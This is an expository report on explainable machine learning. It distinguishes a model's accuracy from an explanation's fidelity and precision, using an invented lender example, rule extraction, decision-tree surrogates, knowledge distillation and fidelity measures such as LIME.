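# Fidelity, accuracy and precision: whether an explanation matches the model, whether the model matches the data, and how much detail an explanation can give up

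## Data, model and explanation: three things to compare

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to recorded examples. A bank, for instance, may have a record of each past borrower's income and employment history, and of whether they repaid. A training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match the repayment records as closely as possible, and the bank then applies the model to new applicants. Many models contain millions of adjustable numbers or more, and a person who reads those numbers learns very little about why one applicant got a loan and another did not. Researchers therefore produce explanations, such as short rules, ranked lists of factors, simplified copies of the model and diagrams of its internal workings.

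Comparisons between the data, the model and the explanation are easy to mix up. *Accuracy* is how well the model's outputs match the recorded outcomes in the data. *Fidelity*, which many authors call faithfulness, is how well an explanation matches the model. Fidelity doesn't depend on the recorded outcomes, so a correct description of a terrible model has high fidelity. A sensible account of how banks ought to lend has low fidelity if the model works some other way.

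Fidelity comes in two kinds. Output fidelity is how closely the outputs an explanation predicts match the model's actual outputs. Process fidelity is how closely the inputs, steps or internal parts an explanation names match those the model uses. An explanation can have high output fidelity but low process fidelity.

*Precision* is how narrowly an explanation limits what the model could be doing. "The model approves some applicants" is true of almost any lending model, so it rules out almost nothing. A correct list of the model's decision for every applicant rules out any other set of decisions. *Coverage*, a related quantity, is the share of inputs the explanation makes a claim about.

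### An invented lender

In this invented example, a lender tests its model on 1,000 applicants and lends to all of them, whatever the model decides, so that the record shows who repaid and who defaulted. The model matches the record when it approves someone who repaid or declines someone who defaulted. It matches for 900 of the 1,000 applicants, so its accuracy is 90%.

An analyst studies the model's decisions and explains them with the rule "it approves incomes above 30,000", which implies that it declines everyone else. The rule gives the same answer as the model for 950 of the 1,000 applicants, so its output fidelity is 95%. All 50 mismatches are among the 150 applicants who earn between 25,000 and 35,000, so the rule matches the model for only 100 people in that group.

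Four applicants show how the two comparisons come apart.

| Applicant | Income | Answer under the rule | Model's decision | Record | Model right? | Rule matches model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60,000 | approve | approve | repaid | yes | yes |
| B | 60,000 | approve | approve | defaulted | no | yes |
| C | 32,000 | approve | decline | defaulted | yes | no |
| D | 32,000 | approve | decline | repaid | no | no |

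For B, the rule correctly describes a bad decision by the model. For C, the model made a good decision and the rule misdescribes it. D is the most misleading case, because the rule matches the repayment record and the model does not. Anyone who checked the rule against that record would count D in its favour, although the rule is wrong about the model.

The analyst could also give a coarser explanation, that the model approves incomes above 35,000 and declines incomes below 25,000, and make no claim about the band between. This explanation is true for all 850 applicants it covers, a coverage of 85%. But a declined applicant on 32,000 learns nothing from it, and people near the cut-off probably have the most reason to ask. Because the model only approves or declines, the analyst can be vaguer about an applicant only by making no claim. If the model gave each applicant a percentage risk of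 default, the analyst could make a vague claim about the band, such as that every risk there lies between 10% and 60%.

None of these figures shows that the model uses income. Suppose it never receives applicants' incomes and instead uses their occupations, which correlate with income. The analyst's rule would still match 950 decisions and would predict the model's decisions as well as before, but it would be a false answer for an applicant who wonders whether a pay rise in the same job would help.

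### The four cases in a real experiment

Explanations of real models fall unevenly across all four rows of that table. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) trained neural networks to recognise two kinds of DNA site, promoters and splice junctions. Promoters are short sequences that start the expression of a gene, and splice junctions are the points where a cell cuts out unneeded material. They then extracted rules from each network in the form "if at least M of these N conditions hold, then…" and compared the rules' answers with the network's on the training examples.

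For splice junctions, the rules and the network agreed 93% of the time, but agreement was 95% where the network was right and 31% where it was wrong. For promoters, they agreed 98% of the time where the network was right and 10% where it was wrong. A promoter question has only two possible answers, so whenever the rules disagreed with a mistaken network, they gave the correct one. This happened for about nine in ten of the network's errors, so most of its mistakes were cases like applicant D. The networks had trained on these same examples and got few of them wrong (around 3% for splice junctions, judging from the three percentages), so the figures for errors come from few examples. Even so, the pattern is clear enough, and someone who read the rules to find out where the network fails would have missed most of the failures. Bewley, in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black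 Box Agent?*, calls it an actively bad result when an explanation does better at the task than the model it is meant to explain, because the model's limits then become harder to see.

### Explanation accuracy and decision accuracy at NIST

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction in different terms. It proposes four principles for an explainable system. The system should supply an explanation, the intended audience should understand it, and it should correctly reflect the reason for the output or the system's process. The system should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output. A clear but false explanation could satisfy the first two principles, and the third, called explanation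 accuracy, is meant to rule it out.

Phillips and colleagues distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's judgment is correct. They write that the explanation may or may not describe how the system reached its conclusion, regardless of decision accuracy. Decision accuracy is accuracy as defined above, while explanation accuracy is fidelity, and mostly process fidelity, since its definition is about reasons and process. They also connect their term with existing work on "fidelity".

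They add that explanation accuracy has to take account of the level of detail. A neuroscientist describes a new finding differently to a colleague, an undergraduate and her parents, and the simpler versions lack nuances that a complete account would need. They also give the example of a weather alert, "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", in which the words "Tornado Warning" serve as the explanation. On some metrics this would not count as highly accurate, because it omits why forecasters issued the warning. Yet its brevity is appropriate, since a wide public has to understand it and act quickly. They conclude that metrics for explanation accuracy should be flexible.

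The observation is right, but "accuracy" now refers to two different defects, falsehood and imprecision. The tornado alert is imprecise, but nothing in it is false. A long technical bulletin that gave the wrong reason for the warning would be precise but false. A metric that marked both down for inaccuracy would not show which defect each had, as separate terms would.

One reason to consider an explanation's fidelity and its level of detail together is that omissions can mislead. Phillips and colleagues quote Adrian Weller, who compares a faithful explanation to "the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth" and requires that it hide no important details. If the analyst told a regulator only that the model approves incomes above 35,000, the regulator might infer that it declines everyone below. The analyst could prevent that inference by adding that the explanation doesn't cover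 incomes between 25,000 and 35,000. This adds no detail about how the model treats that band, so an explanation can remain coarse and still state what it leaves out.

### The criteria of 1995

Most of this vocabulary comes from work on extracting if-then rules from neural networks. Towell and Shavlik already judged their rules both by accuracy on unseen examples and by fidelity, meaning the rules' ability to mimic the network. Two years later Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*, reviewed the field, arguing that neural networks might never realise their full potential without some capacity for explanation. Their survey set out four criteria for extracted rules, and Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, still described these as the prevailing framework nine years on. He gives the usual measures:

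- Fidelity: the percentage of test examples on which the rules and the network give the same classification.
- Accuracy: the percentage of test examples that the rules classify correctly.
- Consistency: whether rules extracted after different training sessions classify the test examples in the same way.
- Comprehensibility: the number of rules, and the number of conditions in each.

"Accuracy" in this list means how well the rules, not the network, match the data. This third comparison, between the explanation and the data, matters to someone who plans to replace the network with the rules, but is irrelevant to someone who will keep using the network. Zhou thought that replacing the network was the field's main goal.

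Similar scores on the task can easily be mistaken for fidelity. Johansson, König and Niklasson (2004), in *The Truth is in There*, evolved short rules to imitate neural networks that predicted whether a car brand's advertising would have a good week. Under the heading of fidelity, they report that the rules and the networks performed very similarly. One of their measures was the share of people who named a brand first when interviewers asked about car adverts. On this measure, the rules and the networks for Ford were each right in 80% of the 50 test weeks. They could have agreed every week, or disagreed in 20 weeks if their ten errors each fell in different weeks. For Hyundai, the rules predicted much better than the networks, with 94% of weeks right against 74%, so the two must have disagreed in at least ten of the 50 weeks, and the rules cannot have been a close copy.

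The 1995 list does not include precision. Comprehensibility measures an explanation's size, so it can't stand in for precision, even though short explanations usually leave things out. The analyst's rule, "it approves incomes above 30,000", is shorter than the coarse alternative and gives a definite prediction for 150 more applicants. It is both easier to read and more precise, and its errors come from those extra predictions.

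### Other uses of the words, and explanations that merely persuade

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveys the mathematical definitions in the literature and finds that papers use the same word for different quantities and different words for the same quantity. What one paper calls robustness is called stability in another and even fidelity in a third. "Accuracy" may refer to the model's match with the data, the extracted rules' match with the data (as in 1995) or the explanation's match with the model (as at NIST). "Precision" most often means a score for classifiers, the share of the cases a model flags that really belong to the flagged class. In a laboratory it means how closely repeated measurements agree. This report uses the word in neither sense. The survey sorts nearly all the computable properties it found into robustness, fidelity, compactness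 and homogeneity (whether an explanation's quality is equal across groups), so it has no separate category for precision in this report's sense.

People can find an explanation convincing even when it has no fidelity. The clearest evidence comes from people explaining their own behaviour. Phillips and colleagues review studies of "choice blindness", in which participants misremember an earlier decision and then give reasons for a choice they never made. However fluent those reasons are, they have no fidelity, because the decision they describe never happened. The same review cites findings that people misreport which facial features they use to recognise someone, which is a failure of process fidelity in a task that people can do well.

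An explanation can mislead even when it reproduces a model's outputs. Phillips and colleagues describe two ways to do this deliberately. The first exploits tools that explain a decision by feeding the model slightly altered copies of the input and observing what changes. A developer can wrap a biased classifier in code that preserves its decisions on real inputs but changes its answers on the altered copies, so the tool describes behaviour that no real applicant encounters. In the second, called "fairwashing", someone builds readable models that approximate an unfair model but are much fairer, then presents them as the explanation.

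High output fidelity does not protect against the second method. Suppose the invented lender's 50 mismatches were all people from one neighbourhood, with incomes just above 30,000, whom the model declined. The explanation "It approves incomes above 30,000" would still match 95% of the model's decisions and sound reasonable to a regulator, but the 5% it got wrong would be the discrimination the regulator was looking for.

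## Surrogates: how matching the model limits matching the data

The analyst's income rule is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates another model's outputs to explain it. A surrogate gives definite answers of its own, so an analyst can score it against both the model and the recorded outcomes. If it nearly always agrees with the model, it can't match the data much better or much worse than the model does, and the largest possible difference is simple to calculate.

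### Growing a tree from a network

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented an algorithm called TREPAN, which builds a decision tree to imitate a neural network. A decision tree is a series of questions about the input, in which each answer leads either to another question or to a final classification. Most tree-learning programs work from recorded examples and their outcomes. TREPAN keeps the examples but replaces their outcomes with the network's own classifications. It then grows the tree one question at a time:

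1. It finds the endpoint where another question could do most for fidelity. Each endpoint's score is the share of inputs that reach it, multiplied by the share of those inputs that the tree and the network classify differently. An endpoint that 20% of inputs reach, with disagreement on a tenth of them, scores 0.02. One that only 5% reach, with disagreement on half, scores 0.025 and comes first.
2. It chooses a question for that endpoint. It starts from the best single condition and tries adding more, so the question may end up as "do at least M of these N conditions hold?", the form that Towell and Shavlik used for their rules.
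3. It considers at least 1,000 inputs before it settles on a question. Few training examples reach the lower parts of a tree, so TREPAN makes up the number with random inputs that fit all the answers on the way down, and the network classifies those too.
4. It leaves an endpoint alone once it has strong evidence that the network puts at least 95% of the inputs there in one class. It stops altogether when the tree has 15 questions.

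The numbers in this list are the settings from Craven and Shavlik's experiments. TREPAN needs only the network's outputs, so it would work on any kind of classifier. The random inputs are a weak point because TREPAN draws each feature's value separately and can combine values that never occur together in a real case. Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity on real examples that neither the network nor the tree had trained on.

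The finished tree classifies every possible input, whereas a local surrogate imitates a model only near a single input. The tree is therefore as precise as any explanation of a classifier's decisions can be. But a tree of 15 questions can't reproduce everything a large network does, and because it gives an answer for every input, whatever it leaves out leads to wrong predictions of the network's output.

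### What agreement with the model implies about the data

Take a model with yes/no outputs. Where the surrogate and the model agree, they are right or wrong together. Where they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Compared with the model, the surrogate therefore loses every disagreement where the model was right and gains every disagreement where the model was wrong:

> surrogate's match with the data = model's accuracy − disagreements where the model was right + disagreements where the model was wrong

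The lender's model has an accuracy of 90% on 1,000 applicants, and the income rule disagrees with it about 50 of the same 1,000. If the model was right about all 50, the rule matches the repayment record for 850 applicants. If the model was wrong about all 50, the rule matches it for 950. The rule's accuracy is therefore between 85% and 95%, and narrowing that range requires looking at the disputed cases.

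The range is smaller when the model makes few errors. Suppose the model had been right about 980 applicants. At most 20 of the 50 disagreements could then be on its errors, and at least 30 would be on its correct decisions, so the rule would match the record for 93% to 97% of applicants. More generally, a yes/no surrogate that disagrees with its model on more than twice as many inputs as the model gets wrong must match the data worse than the model does. The same limits hold when there are three or more possible answers, although a surrogate that disagrees with a mistaken model may then be wrong too.

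The equation can also show how many of the model's errors the surrogate repeats, given the model's accuracy, the surrogate's accuracy on the data and how often the surrogate agrees with the model. Craven and Shavlik published all three figures for four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, predicting the party of members of the US Congress from their votes, finding protein-coding regions in DNA and recognising promoters. The last column of the table below comes from the equation, on the assumption that the heart task was the usual yes/no version.

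| Task | Network's accuracy | Tree's match with the data | Output fidelity | Network's errors that the tree repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | about 90% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | about 83% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | about 58% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | about 40% |

The protein-coding tree agrees with its network on more than 90% of inputs, but it gives the correct answer on about 40% of the network's errors, so those errors don't show up in the explanation. The 40% figure is fairly reliable because the network got roughly 1,200 of the data set's 20,000 examples wrong. The other three networks made fewer than 50 errors each, so their figures are less reliable, but the promoter result is in the same direction as Towell and Shavlik's.

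For models that predict numbers, the counterpart of these limits is a triangle inequality. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) between two sets of numbers is the square root of their average squared difference. It behaves like a straight-line distance, so the data, the model and the surrogate are like the corners of a triangle, and no side can be longer than the other two together:

> |RMSE(model, data) − RMSE(surrogate, model)| ≤ RMSE(surrogate, data) ≤ RMSE(model, data) + RMSE(surrogate, model)

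If a model's predictions of medical bills have an RMSE of $4,000, and a surrogate's predictions differ from the model's by an RMSE of $1,000, the surrogate's RMSE on the bills themselves lies between $3,000 and $5,000.

An exact identity shows where in that range a surrogate falls. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, prove it for one model that learns to imitate another, and with mean squared error (MSE) it comes to this:

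> MSE(surrogate, data) = MSE(model, data) + MSE(surrogate, model) + 2 × average of (data − model) × (model − surrogate)

The last term depends on the direction in which the surrogate departs from the model. Suppose the model predicts $10,000 for a patient whose bill was $12,000. A surrogate that predicts $11,000 departs towards the actual bill and contributes a negative amount to the term, while one that predicts $9,000 departs away from it and contributes a positive amount. Both are $1,000 from the model, so any measure of fidelity based on distance gives them the same score.

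### Zhou's dilemma

When a network misclassifies an input, rules extracted from it either copy the mistake and match the data less well, or give the correct answer and match the network less well. Zhou called this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma in 2004. He had met it in his own work, where one configuration of an extraction algorithm produced rules with high fidelity and a moderate match with the data, and another configuration did the reverse. He could not choose between them using the usual criteria, which required both fidelity and a good match with the data.

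Matching the model conflicts with matching the data only on inputs that the model gets wrong. Everywhere else, a change that brings the surrogate closer to the model also brings it closer to the data. Craven and Shavlik's tree and network disagreed on 5.9% of heart cases. The network was right in most of these, about 4.3% of all cases, and correcting the tree on them would have improved both its fidelity and its accuracy. But a surrogate can't match both the model and the data perfectly unless the model itself is perfect. The lender's model matches the record for about 90% of applicants, so a rule that matched either one perfectly would match the other for only about 90%.

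Zhou answered that researchers had mixed up two goals. One is to extract rules *using* a neural network, as a means of getting an accurate, readable system. Fidelity is then irrelevant, so Zhou would drop it from the four criteria of 1995. The other is to extract rules *for* a neural network, to understand how it works. Here he would keep fidelity and drop the rules' match with the data. He noted that many researchers had extracted rules that did better on new examples than the network they came from. Others have since seen the same in circuits, the parts of a network that researchers isolate to explain it. This improvement is useful only to someone who wants to replace the network with the rules or the circuit.

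TREPAN did well as a way of using a network. On all four tasks, its trees matched the data better than trees that two standard programs learned directly from the recorded outcomes, and the difference was statistically significant on every task except promoters. For heart disease, TREPAN's accuracy was 81.8%, against 71.0% and 74.6% for the other programs. For protein coding, its tree, with 10 questions on average, was slightly more accurate than one with 155. TREPAN probably did better because it can generate as many labelled inputs as it needs, while the other programs run short of examples towards the bottom of the tree. As a way of understanding the network, TREPAN did worst on promoters, where its tree repeated fewer than half of the network's errors, so someone studying the tree would miss most of them.

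Bewley restated the dilemma for any measure of loss, so that it covers numerical predictions as well as classifications. Unless the model is the only perfect solution to the task, a surrogate with no error on the data can still copy the model imperfectly, and vice versa. Bewley agrees with Zhou that there is no coherent halfway point between the two goals and that researchers should choose one and stick to it. This seems right for what a surrogate should optimise, but less clearly right for what its makers should report. A lender that has not yet decided whether to keep its model would want to see separate scores for fidelity and accuracy.

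Bewley also extended the argument to agents, which are programs that take a series of actions in a changing environment, such as a program that drives a simulated car. An agent's actions usually have no recorded "correct" answer, so the nearest thing to accuracy is the total reward the agent collects. Fidelity also becomes ambiguous, because an analyst can compare the surrogate's actions with the original's in the situations the original encounters, in those the surrogate encounters when it takes control, or only in the situations that matter most. These comparisons give different scores because an early disagreement can lead the surrogate into situations the original would never reach.

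In earlier work that Bewley cites, decision trees learned to imitate programs that drive a simulated car. The largest trees chose the same action as the original program in more than 99.9% of unseen test cases, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. The limits above apply to each separate decision but not to the outcome of a whole drive, where a single different action can cause or prevent a crash.

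### A straight line through a network's predictions

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured how much a surrogate's fidelity and predictive success can differ when the surrogate is as simple as possible. Eshbaugh trained neural networks to predict numbers, then fitted a linear model, which adds up the inputs with fixed weights, to each network's predictions. Eshbaugh also fitted a baseline linear model directly to the data.

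All the scores are R-squared values, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always giving the average. The surrogate's R-squared against the network, which Eshbaugh calls the "linearity score", measures output fidelity. As a check, Eshbaugh used artificial data from a wavy curve, *x* sin *x*, which is symmetrical about zero, so the best straight line through it is flat. The network scored 0.98 on these data, while the baseline and the surrogate each scored about −0.01. The linearity score was also −0.01.

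The striking result comes from a data set of people's medical insurance costs:

| Comparison | R-squared |
|---|---|
| Surrogate against the network (fidelity) | 0.92 |
| Network against the data | 0.87 |
| Linear baseline against the data | 0.78 |
| Surrogate against the data | 0.67 |

So a surrogate that reproduces 92% of the variation in the network's predictions predicts real costs less accurately than a plain regression does. Eshbaugh concludes that the network's advantage over the baseline comes from behaviour the surrogate misses.

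No linear surrogate can beat a plain regression on the data the regression was fitted to, because the regression is by construction the linear model that fits those data best. This explains why the surrogate did no better than the baseline, but not the size of the gap. We can test whether the figures are consistent by assuming that both linear models are the best possible of their kind and that all four scores come from the same data. With the variance of the costs set to 1, the squared errors are 0.13 for the network, 0.22 for the baseline and 0.33 for the surrogate.

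The baseline is the best linear fit to the costs, and the surrogate is the best linear fit to the network's predictions, so the difference between them is the best linear fit to the network's errors. The baseline's errors are uncorrelated with any linear combination of the inputs, so the surrogate's squared error of 0.33 is the sum of the baseline's 0.22 and the squared difference between the two fits, 0.11. Of the network's total squared error of 0.13, 0.11 is therefore linearly predictable from its inputs. Fitting a linear regression to the network's errors and adding it to the network's predictions could raise the network's R-squared from 0.87 to about 0.98.

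It is hard to believe that training would miss so easy an improvement. The figures are also compatible only if the network's predictions had about a third more variance than the costs (or roughly equal variance, allowing for rounding), whereas a well-fitted model's predictions normally vary less than the data. So at least one of the assumptions is probably false. Eshbaugh doesn't report how the medical data were divided between fitting and testing, but the artificial example, where the line scored −0.01, suggests a possible explanation. A best-fitting line can't score below zero on the data used to fit it, because a flat line at the average already scores zero. The line was therefore either tested on different data or not quite the best fit. The same could be true of the medical surrogate, in which case part of the 0.11 reflects how the lines were fitted and tested.

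Eshbaugh's general claim still holds. If the network's predictions vary about as much as the costs do, the triangle inequality allows a surrogate with a fidelity of 0.92 to score anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.99 on the data, so 0.67 is low but possible. At the other extreme, if the network had left no linearly predictable error, its best linear surrogate would have been identical to the baseline. An analyst studying it would have learned nothing about how the network differs from a plain regression, which was the reason for using a network.

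In a third experiment, Eshbaugh predicted Californian house prices, training only on the middle 80% of the income distribution and testing on that group and both tails. In the middle group, the surrogate's RMSE was 0.72 and the network's was 0.52. In the top tenth, the surrogate predicted prices better than the network it was imitating, with an RMSE of 0.84 against 0.93. By Hara and Hino's identity, this can happen only if the surrogate's predictions tended to differ from the network's in the direction of the true prices. The reversal could not be seen from fidelity, which was about 0.65 in both groups. In the bottom tenth, fidelity fell to 0.29, yet the surrogate was only moderately worse than the network, with an RMSE of 0.68 against 0.55.

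### A bound for a different kind of fidelity

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves a theorem that seems to contradict these results. Its title is "Fidelity Bounds Excess Risk", and its conclusion is that a model built with the help of an explanation approaches the best achievable performance as the explanation's fidelity becomes perfect. The bound is:

> extra expected loss ≤ 2*B* × √(*D*/2)

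*B* is the largest loss that a single prediction can incur. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how much the real distribution of the data differs from the distribution that the explanation implies. Switching between the two distributions changes any model's expected loss by at most *B* × √(*D*/2). The proof makes this switch twice, so the bound is twice that amount. It is fairly loose. If *B* is 1 and *D* is 0.02, the model's expected loss can be up to 0.2 above the best achievable.

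Li defines fidelity as how closely an explanation reflects the true relationships between features and outcomes in the data, which removes the contradiction. The theorem connects an explanation's match with the data to a model's match with the data, and it also assumes that better fidelity lowers *D*. Li's illustration fits this reading. The language model GPT-4o predicted artificial credit scores that Li had generated from a known formula. Its RMSE was 5.97 with no explanation, 3.36 with a version of the formula containing 10% noise, and 0.81 with the exact formula. The "explanation" described the source of the data, and there was no other model for it to match. An exact description of a bad model could be very far from the true relationships in the data, and Li's bound would then guarantee very little.

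Li does recognise the distinction elsewhere, in a table that separates explanations of the fitted model, the observed data, the population behind the data and the causal mechanism. In this table, each level requires stronger evidence than the one before.

### Faithful descriptions of poor formulas

If fidelity and accuracy are separate, it should be possible to describe a bad model very well. Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026) report such a case in *Evolving Explanations*. They used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits the data. A language model then explained the formula in plain language, and a second copy of the same model, with different instructions, tried to reconstruct the formula from the explanation alone. The explanation passed if the outputs of the original and reconstructed formulas never differed by more than 2% of the standard deviation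 of the recorded outcomes on 200 random inputs.

Explanations could have five levels of detail. The lowest gave only the overall trend, and the next named each term and its direction. Higher levels added relative sizes, then interactions, and finally a full account of every term. The procedure began at the lowest level and moved up only after a failure.

Of 250 runs, 84% produced an explanation that passed. On one artificial data set, built from trigonometric functions, the formulas fit the data poorly, with R-squared values of 0.12 to 0.30, but 90% of the runs passed. On another, the formulas had R-squared values of 0.70 to 0.79, but only 62% passed. Mayrhuber and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a property of the explanation and the formula together, regardless of how well the formula fits the data.

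That conclusion follows from the design, since the test never compares a prediction with a recorded outcome. The exact pass rates are less informative, because the test may have been easiest for the worst formulas. The tolerance depends on the spread of the outcomes, and a poor formula's predictions usually vary much less than the outcomes. For a formula with an R-squared of 0.12, fitted in the usual way, the tolerance would be about 6% of the spread of its predictions, compared with about 2% for a nearly perfect formula.

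A bigger doubt is that 63% of the passing runs passed at the second-lowest level of detail, where the instruction was to name the terms and the direction of their effects. Such a description should rarely be enough, because "the prediction rises with body mass and falls with age" fits many different formulas. If one term can move the prediction by a full standard deviation of the outcome, its coefficient has to be right to within a few per cent to pass the test.

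Sometimes naming the terms gives the whole formula. On one data set the program always found the product of two inputs, and every run passed. On a diabetes data set the formulas were linear, with 9 to 13 components and presumably fitted coefficients, and 80% of runs passed, typically at the level of terms and directions. Directions alone don't give the coefficients, so either the second language model guessed them very accurately or the explanations included them. The latter seems much more likely, but Mayrhuber and colleagues print none of the explanations, so readers can't check. The second model also had some help besides the explanation, since after a failed attempt it could try again with a note on how large its error had been, although most successful runs needed only one attempt.

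If the texts did quote the coefficients, their high fidelity is real, but they were far more precise than their level suggests. The experiment would then support the claim that a faithful explanation can describe a poor model, but not the claim that a coarse explanation is usually enough to reconstruct one.

### Distillation: imitation on a larger scale

The largest body of evidence on imitation comes from knowledge distillation, in which a small network, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student is usually meant to use less compute, and it is no easier to read than the teacher, so it is not an explanation. But the same arithmetic applies to it, and the experiments are much larger than those with rules and trees.

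*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) separated a student's fidelity to its teacher from its performance on new data, which most earlier work had not done carefully. On handwritten digits, a small student with the same design as its teacher agreed with it on over 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, students with the same design as their teachers agreed with them on less than 80% of test images, even after training on 50,000 extra synthetic images. When the teacher was a group of five networks, the best method reached 86% agreement.

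Those students could have matched their teacher perfectly by using its settings, but training didn't find a perfect match. In a simplified experiment, a student agreed with its teacher on 79% of the images it was learning to match, and on only 83% after more than sixteen times as much training. When Stanton and colleagues started training a student from settings close enough to the teacher's final ones, agreement rose to nearly 100%.

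Imperfect copying sometimes improved the student's accuracy. When the student had the same design as its teacher and few extra images, it scored higher than the teacher on the test, and its score fell as its fidelity rose. A perfect copy would have had exactly the teacher's accuracy, so the student could only do better by differing from it. When the teacher was made of three networks and was considerably more accurate than a single student, higher fidelity brought slightly higher accuracy. By the earlier equation, a student loses more by departing from a good teacher because more of the departures fall on inputs where the teacher was right.

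Stanton and colleagues also point out that two accurate models must agree on many inputs even if neither has learned from the other. If one is right on 75% of inputs and another on 95%, they must both be right on at least 70%. A difference in accuracy also limits agreement, so if one is right on 55% and another on 95%, they can agree on at most 60%. For the invented lender, any rule that matches 90% of the repayment record must agree with the model about at least 80% of applicants, even if the rule's writer never saw the model. To account for agreement that comes from accuracy alone, Stanton and colleagues trained control students on a different teacher. These often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did, so much of the measured fidelity came from teachers and students being right about the same images.

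Later experiments have found no single relationship between fidelity and performance:

- *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a strong positive correlation on small data sets between a student's fidelity and its gain from having a teacher, although fidelity never reached 100%.
- *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between agreement and performance for language models.
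- *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026) compares four pairs of image classifiers and finds roughly the same agreement in each, although only some of the students gained from having a teacher.

These differences are not surprising, because the effect of a given amount of disagreement depends on whether the student departs from the teacher's correct answers or from its mistakes. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) examines these mistakes in jet tagging, the task of identifying which kind of particle produced a spray of debris in a collider. Distillation brought the student's predicted probabilities closer to the teacher's in all 30 teacher–student pairs, and it removed many more mistakes than it added. But a student trained without a teacher did better than the teacher on some jets, and on those jets distillation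 pulled the student towards the teacher's mistakes.

In the theoretical model Hara and Hino use to prove their identity, a fidelity score can miss this problem completely. They give the true process behind the data a factor that the teacher can't represent, and vary the factor's strength. Because the student learns only from the teacher, its training and its final distance from the teacher stay the same however strong the factor is, but its error on the real task rises as the factor gets stronger. Hara and Hino recommend tracking the gap between the student's error on the task and its error in copying the teacher, which equals the teacher's own error when the copy is perfect.

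## How fidelity is measured

An analyst can count how often a surrogate agrees with its model, but many explanations don't make predictions that can be compared with the model's. If a lender tells an applicant that it declined her because of missed payments and a short credit history, nobody can work out from that what the model would decide about anyone else. Similarly, Subhash and colleagues note that a feature attribution, a list of numbers that divides a model's output among its inputs, doesn't produce predictions by itself. To check these explanations, an analyst first has to turn them into claims that could be false.

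*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) builds on this point to give a general account of fidelity measures. A measure needs a definite claim about the model, because the explanation "missed payments" could mean that the model would have approved the applicant without them, or that they would have been enough for a refusal on their own. It also needs comparison points, which are other inputs on which to run the model, such as the same application with the missed payments removed. Finally, it needs a way to combine the results into one score, usually an average.

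The general idea of fidelity leaves these choices open. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published measures in this form and find that they test different claims, so two measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders without either being faulty. In their view, there is no single correct measure. An auditor should ask what the explanation means in the setting where people use it, and then justify using a measure that tests that claim.

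### Agreement with the model's outputs

For a surrogate, the claim is simply that the model will give a certain output. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, write output fidelity as:

> output fidelity = (1/*N*) × sum over *N* inputs of *L*(model's output, surrogate's output)

*L* scores each pair of outputs. If it gives 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, the result is the percentage of matches.

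The analyst has to choose how much of the output the surrogate must match. *UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) explains an image classifier that scores every type of scene and picks the highest. Its surrogates predict the classifier's output from concepts in the picture, such as whether there is a bed. On 20 types of scene, surrogates trained to match all the scores ended up at an average distance of 2.2 from them, against 23.8 for those trained only to pick the same scene. Some of that difference is automatic, because a surrogate can pick the same scene with scores on a very different scale. But a surrogate that only picks the same scene can't show how close the classifier came to a different answer.

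High percentage agreement is also easy to achieve when a model nearly always gives the same answer. Balagopalan and colleagues adjusted a model that predicts which law students will pass the bar exam, to make its predictions more equal across racial groups. When they reduced the difference between groups to about one percentage point, the model predicted a pass for over 99% of students. The explanation "it predicts that everyone passes" would then have an output fidelity of over 99%, although it doesn't explain why the model predicts that some students will fail.

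The best-known method for building a local surrogate is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. To explain the model's output for one input, LIME:

1. makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words from a text;
2. runs the model on every copy;
3. gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original;
4. fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results, with errors on heavily weighted copies counting most.

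The explanation is the simple model *g* with the lowest value of:

> [sum over copies *z* of *π*(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²] + *Ω*(*g*)

Here *f*(*z*) is the model's output for a copy, *g*(*z*) is the simple model's output and *π*(*z*) is the weight. The sum measures how badly *g* matches the model near the input. *Ω*(*g*) is a penalty for complexity, which might grow with the number of inputs that *g* uses. LIME therefore accepts a somewhat worse match to get a shorter explanation.

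The result depends on how quickly the sample weights shrink with distance from the input. Suppose the lender's model gives a 60% risk of default to anyone earning under 25,000 and a 10% risk to anyone earning over 35,000, with a steady fall in between. For an applicant on 60,000, LIME with a narrow neighbourhood will show that income makes no difference, while a wide neighbourhood will show that higher income lowers the risk. Both results are reasonable for their neighbourhoods, but a reader who sees only the feature weights can't tell which neighbourhood they describe. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) criticise feature-importance methods in general on these grounds, because if a method doesn't specify where its approximation holds, it is unclear whether the explanation applies to any other input.

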